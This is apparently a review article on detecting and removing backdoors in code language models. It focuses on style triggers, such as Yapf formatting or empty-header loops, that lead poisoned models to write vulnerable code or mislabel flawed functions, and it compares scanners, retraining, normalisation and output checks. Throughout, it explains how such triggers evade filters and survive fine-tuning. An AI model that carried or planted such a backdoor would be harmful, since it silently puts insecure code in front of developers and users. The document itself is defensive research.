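| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammar-based | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammar-based | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The paper reports an improvement in six attacks, with an average reduction of 41.67 percentage points, but its results show a lower success rate in only five, with an average reduction of 50 points.

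A real defender might not achieve these results, because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing which ones worked. The right number of directions depends on the poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't know. At a 1% rate, the attack still succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Le and colleagues suggest that defenders can recognise heavy poisoning when the model scores unusually well on test data from the same poisoned source, and recommend the low-rate settings otherwise.

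They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed is a poor guide to whether the backdoor will still work, and that the share of remaining examples that are clean was a much better one. Researchers can use this second measure to compare defences on data they have poisoned themselves, but a defender can't calculate it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

Le and colleagues didn't test style triggers. Spectral signatures may be able to perform better than they did in Ye and colleagues' results, but nobody has shown that tuning would close the gap.

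### Asking people to review the data

Ye and colleagues also asked 20 people with computer science backgrounds to look for poisoned code. They told ten participants about backdoors in image models and the other ten about backdoors in language models. Everyone reviewed 450 pieces of code, 50 for each of nine triggers, and each group decided by majority vote.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples found | Flagged examples that were poisoned |
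|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 92% and 100% | 78% and 86% |
| Adaptive names | 58% and 75% | 54% and 64% |
| Fragment added to names | 50% and 67% | 43% and 57% |
| Style | 42% and 50% | 36% and 46% |

In each pair, the first figure is for the group that had learned about image models. Style triggers were the hardest to spot, but both groups did better than guessing.

The paper reports both that 10 of the 50 examples in each set were poisoned and that 25% were, which can't both be right. The percentages fit 12 poisoned examples best. If so, the better group's results for style amount to finding six of the 12 poisoned examples and wrongly flagging seven of the 38 clean ones.

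Reviewers would be much less useful on a real dataset, where poisoned code is rarer. At the same error rates, reviewers checking 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, would find 50 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 1,800 clean ones. The participants also knew that some of the code was poisoned, which a reviewer of ordinary contributions would have no reason to suspect.

### Counting style patterns

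Ye and colleagues also propose measuring how common each style pattern normally is and looking for unusual changes. They didn't test this either, but their figures suggest how it could work for defect detection.

About 54% of the functions in their dataset are flawed. Suppose that 1.71% of unpoisoned functions contain a `for` loop with an empty header, as in The Stack, and that an attacker adds this loop to 1% of the training examples and labels them all as sound. Of the roughly 21,900 training functions, about 590 would then contain the loop, and only about 34% of those would be labeled "flawed", compared with 54% in the whole dataset. A 20-point difference in a group of that size is far too large to be due to chance.

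The gap would give reviewers a few hundred examples to check instead of thousands, but it wouldn't prove that the data is poisoned, since a carefully tested project might happen to use the same loop. This approach works only for patterns someone has thought to count. For a model that writes code, the team would also need to scan the training outputs for vulnerabilities and compare the results for each pattern.

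### Normalising the training data

A team can also rewrite all its training data in one style to remove a trigger, even one nobody has identified. The result depends on the style chosen. Ye and colleagues tested this on CodeBERT, with the empty-header loop as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned. Rewriting the loops in another `for` form cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%, rewriting them as `while` loops had no effect, and rewriting them in the trigger form raised the rate to 99%.

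It would be sensible to rewrite every construct in its most common form, which an attacker is unlikely to have chosen because common patterns make weak triggers. However, this would require rules for many constructs, and no tool can reduce all equivalent programs to one form, because program equivalence is undecidable.

Normalising only some coding habits may do very little to stop a backdoor. Ye and colleagues trained three models on triggers that combined the empty-header loop with an unusual form of increment. With both habits present, the triggers worked 81% to 83% of the time, averaged over three poisoning rates. The average fell by only about two points without the increment, but to between 27% and 32% without the loop. Normalising increments but not loops would therefore leave these backdoors almost intact.

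Language models can rewrite more kinds of pattern at once. Ye and colleagues had ten of them rewrite poisoned examples in a standard style, then checked whether the trigger was still there. The models removed 63% of style triggers on average, compared with about 97% of inserted ones. Removal of style triggers ranged from 48% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 77% for Llama 3 70B. The Qwen model was the least effective of the ten, although Ye and colleagues describe it as the most effective.

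Removing 63% of the triggers might not be enough. If 5% of the training data were poisoned, about 1.8% would still contain the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the selected style triggers had worked 70% to 98% of the time on CodeBERT. But the researchers didn't retrain a model on the rewritten code, so they didn't measure how well the backdoor would survive. All ten models are old by now, and newer ones might remove more triggers, especially if told exactly which forms to use.

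Ye and colleagues consider language models too slow and expensive for routine cleaning of datasets with millions of examples. Cleaning a million files of 1,000 tokens each would require reading about a billion tokens and writing about as many, and someone would have to check that the rewritten programs still worked. Rule-based tools are much cheaper and give the same result every time, so Ye and colleagues want researchers to develop better ones. A team could also use language models only on the examples that pattern counts have flagged.

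### Scanning a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data. Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that looks for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but it does need access to the weights.

The scanner relies on three signs. First, when a prompt contains a trigger, the model attends to it almost independently of the surrounding text, and the output becomes unusually predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to leak examples of the data used to poison them. Third, parts of a trigger or slightly altered versions of it often work too. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

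Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and Microsoft says open-ended generation of insecure code is a harder case. Style triggers add another difficulty because the scanner searches for fragments of text, and a formatter's layout is not a fragment of text. If a model's leaked examples kept including vulnerable functions in Yapf style, a person might still notice the connection.

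Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a different approach, which requires a second model that the defender trusts. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

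s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x, trusted) − hₗ(x, suspect)‖,

where hₗ(x, ·) is a model's activation at layer *l* for prompt *x*. The trusted model has learned to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but has seen no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the score should be high for prompts at or near the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested one backdoor that responded to a manner of writing. It fired when a prompt read as if written by someone obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the prompt just mentioned the books. On a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. Microsoft's method would probably have had more trouble with this backdoor, because Haselhorst's team found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

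A formatter's style would be harder to detect this way than an obsession with Harry Potter. The method works only if the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, but a normal collection of code may well include files in Yapf or Black style. The trusted model could then learn to imitate the backdoor too, and the difference between the models would disappear. A defender could avoid this by leaving one style at a time out of the training prompts and testing on that style. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't try this. Some harmless differences between styles might also produce high scores.

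Wei and colleagues report that their style triggers in English got past filters that look for improbable text and, with some disguise, past a scanner that works backwards from suspicious outputs.

### Retraining a downloaded model

Tran and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the 7-billion-parameter CodeQwen1.5 model to remove their own backdoors. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts. The second, BEEAR, searches for changes to the model's internal representations that bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. Each cell of the table gives the share of vulnerable completions for Yapf prompts, followed by the share for unformatted prompts.

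| Vulnerability | No defence | Fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6% / 2.8% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 93.4% / 5.5% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% / 13.2% | 81.9% / 13.7% | 81.8% / 13.5% |
| Command injection | 90.7% / 22.3% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 87.8% / 24.2% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% / 23.8% | 84.6% / 27.0% | 80.7% / 26.3% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% / 17.2% | 60.2% / 16.5% | 57.8% / 14.9% |

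Neither fine-tuning nor BEEAR removed the backdoor, but the paper's summary understates their effect. It states that for every vulnerability, the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time after fine-tuning and more than 80% of the time after BEEAR. For SQL injection, the success rate actually fell by about 12 points to 60.2% after fine-tuning, and by about 15 points to 57.8% after BEEAR.

For command injection, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between formatted and unformatted prompts from 68 points to 41, mostly because the model wrote vulnerable code more often when the trigger was absent. The backdoor became less selective, which might make it easier to notice but would also harm more people.

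Tran and colleagues attribute BEEAR's weakness to the trigger, since BEEAR works best when triggered and ordinary prompts produce clearly different activations inside the model. In plots of the larger Qwen model's activations, the two kinds of prompt overlapped after the first and eighth blocks and separated only slightly after the sixteenth. But the model writes different code for the two kinds of prompt, so it must distinguish them somewhere. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in two language models, although its triggers were fixed text sequences. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the harmful behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to remove a backdoor.

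Tran and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned model on secure code in all five formatter styles, with roughly 1,500 scripts in each. This should be a stronger defence because the training set includes Yapf code with safe completions. For input validation, the attack's success rate fell from 97.6% to 88.6%, but the share of vulnerable completions for unformatted prompts rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. The paper gives no result for SQL injection. For command injection, its figures are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning, which is surprising for two different training sets and may be a copying error.

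In all these tests, the clean dataset was far smaller than the one the attacker used to train the model. A larger clean dataset might work better, but it would cost more, and a team that can afford it may prefer to start from a model it trusts.

### Comparing completions in several styles

If a backdoor depends on style, changing only the style of a prompt should change how often the model writes vulnerable code. A team can test for this by formatting each of ten unfinished scripts in several styles, asking the model to complete every version, and scanning the results for vulnerabilities.

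Consider the model that Tran and colleagues poisoned to neglect input validation. On suitable real-world scripts, it wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of Yapf prompts and 5.8% of unformatted ones. Suppose it treats every style except Yapf as unformatted. The expected numbers of vulnerable completions are

Yapf: 10 × 0.909 ≈ 9.1

each other style: 10 × 0.058 ≈ 0.6.

If the team raises an alarm when at least five of the ten completions in a style are vulnerable, it will almost certainly catch the Yapf backdoor. Each of the other styles has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing a false alarm. No published study appears to have used this test on a model with an unknown backdoor.

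The scripts have to give the model a chance to write the vulnerability, and the scanner has to recognise it. Weaker backdoors also need more prompts. The SQL injection backdoor worked on only 35.3% of suitable Yapf prompts, so ten prompts would produce five or more vulnerable completions only about a quarter of the time. With 100 prompts, Yapf code would be expected to produce about 35 vulnerable completions and unformatted code about one, a difference that would be easy to detect.

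The test misses the backdoor if none of the prompts is in the trigger style. For example, if the trigger were an empty-header loop, formatting the scripts with Black, Yapf and three other tools would not create one. The model would produce about 0.6 vulnerable completions for every style, so it would look safe.

A team can extend the test to naming and syntax, but the number of possible styles grows quickly. At ten prompts per pattern, testing each of Ye and colleagues' 25 patterns separately would take 250 completions. Choosing one pattern from each of their nine types gives up to 5,760 combinations, which would take 57,600 completions. Testing single patterns would still catch many triggers that combine two habits, because the models often relied mainly on one of them.

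The tester may not need to match the trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor, and Microsoft found that parts of a trigger could too. Tran and colleagues' backdoor still worked when Yapf's settings were changed. For input validation in the 7-billion-parameter model, changing one randomly chosen setting lowered the success rate only from about 97% to 91%, and further changes lowered it gradually.

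A team can also test the model with its own code, without guessing what the trigger is. It gives the model real prompts from its developers, then the same prompts after normalisation, and compares how often the output is vulnerable. The original prompts contain whatever habits the developers have, including ones nobody has listed. A large difference would suggest that something in the team's style affects the security of the code the model writes. If there is no difference, the model could still have a backdoor that targets somebody else.

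### Changing the prompt

When Tran and colleagues added requests for secure code to the prompts, the backdoor's success rate changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points for each vulnerability. The requests didn't reduce vulnerable code for unformatted prompts either, so they may have been poor at improving security in general.

Tran and colleagues also tried SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code with a learned prompt made of numbers instead of words. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 20%, but the share of completions that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. They attribute the lower success rate mainly to the broken code. If the 20% refers to all completions, that can't be the whole explanation, because at most about 38% of the completions that compiled were vulnerable, still well below the usual success rates. SVEN may therefore have weakened the backdoor, but it damaged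 the model too much to be practical.

Reformatting the prompt is a more direct defence against a layout trigger. An editor plug-in could run Black on code formatted with Yapf before sending it to the model, then run Yapf on the answer so the developer still sees the usual style. Formatters are fast, and the model wouldn't have to change. But the plug-in would have to reformat everything it sends, including files added for context.

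The wrong formatter would add the trigger to every prompt, so a team could first compare completions across styles and then use the style whose completions have the fewest vulnerabilities. The chosen layout should be very different from the suspected trigger, since small changes to Yapf's settings had little effect. Reformatting might not help if the backdoor responds to any consistently formatted code.

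To handle triggers made of names or syntax, the plug-in would have to normalise more of the code. It could replace a developer's variable names with generic ones and restore the originals in the completion. But good names indicate what code is for, so completions might get worse without them.

An attacker who anticipates a particular defence can sometimes train the model to withstand it, so a team shouldn't rely on reformatting alone.

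### Scanning the generated code

The last chance to catch a vulnerability is to scan the code after the model has written it. A scanner checks for the flaw itself, so it doesn't matter whether the cause was a style trigger, an inserted phrase or an ordinary mistake.

Detection results depend heavily on the scanner. Tran and colleagues ran Meta's CodeShield on vulnerable code from the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model. It detected 74.1% of the command injection flaws in completions of Yapf prompts but none of the input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. They don't report a result for SQL injection.

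The researchers used CodeQL to identify vulnerable code, so it would have caught everything these experiments counted as vulnerable. Any vulnerable completion that it missed would have counted as safe, and the experiments can't show how many there were. A team that uses more than one scanner is less likely to overlook flaws that a single tool misses.

The team should scan each completion together with the code around it, as Tran and colleagues did. A function that passes a file name to the operating system may be safe if another function has already checked the name, and dangerous if not. Reading the model's raw output is also worthwhile, because Tran and colleagues' poisoned models wrote a sentence about the prompt's style before the code.

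Scanning the output is less useful for models that only classify code, because a label contains no code to scan. If a poisoned defect detector labels a flawed function as sound, the team would have to examine the function with a separate tool, or change its style and see whether the label changes.
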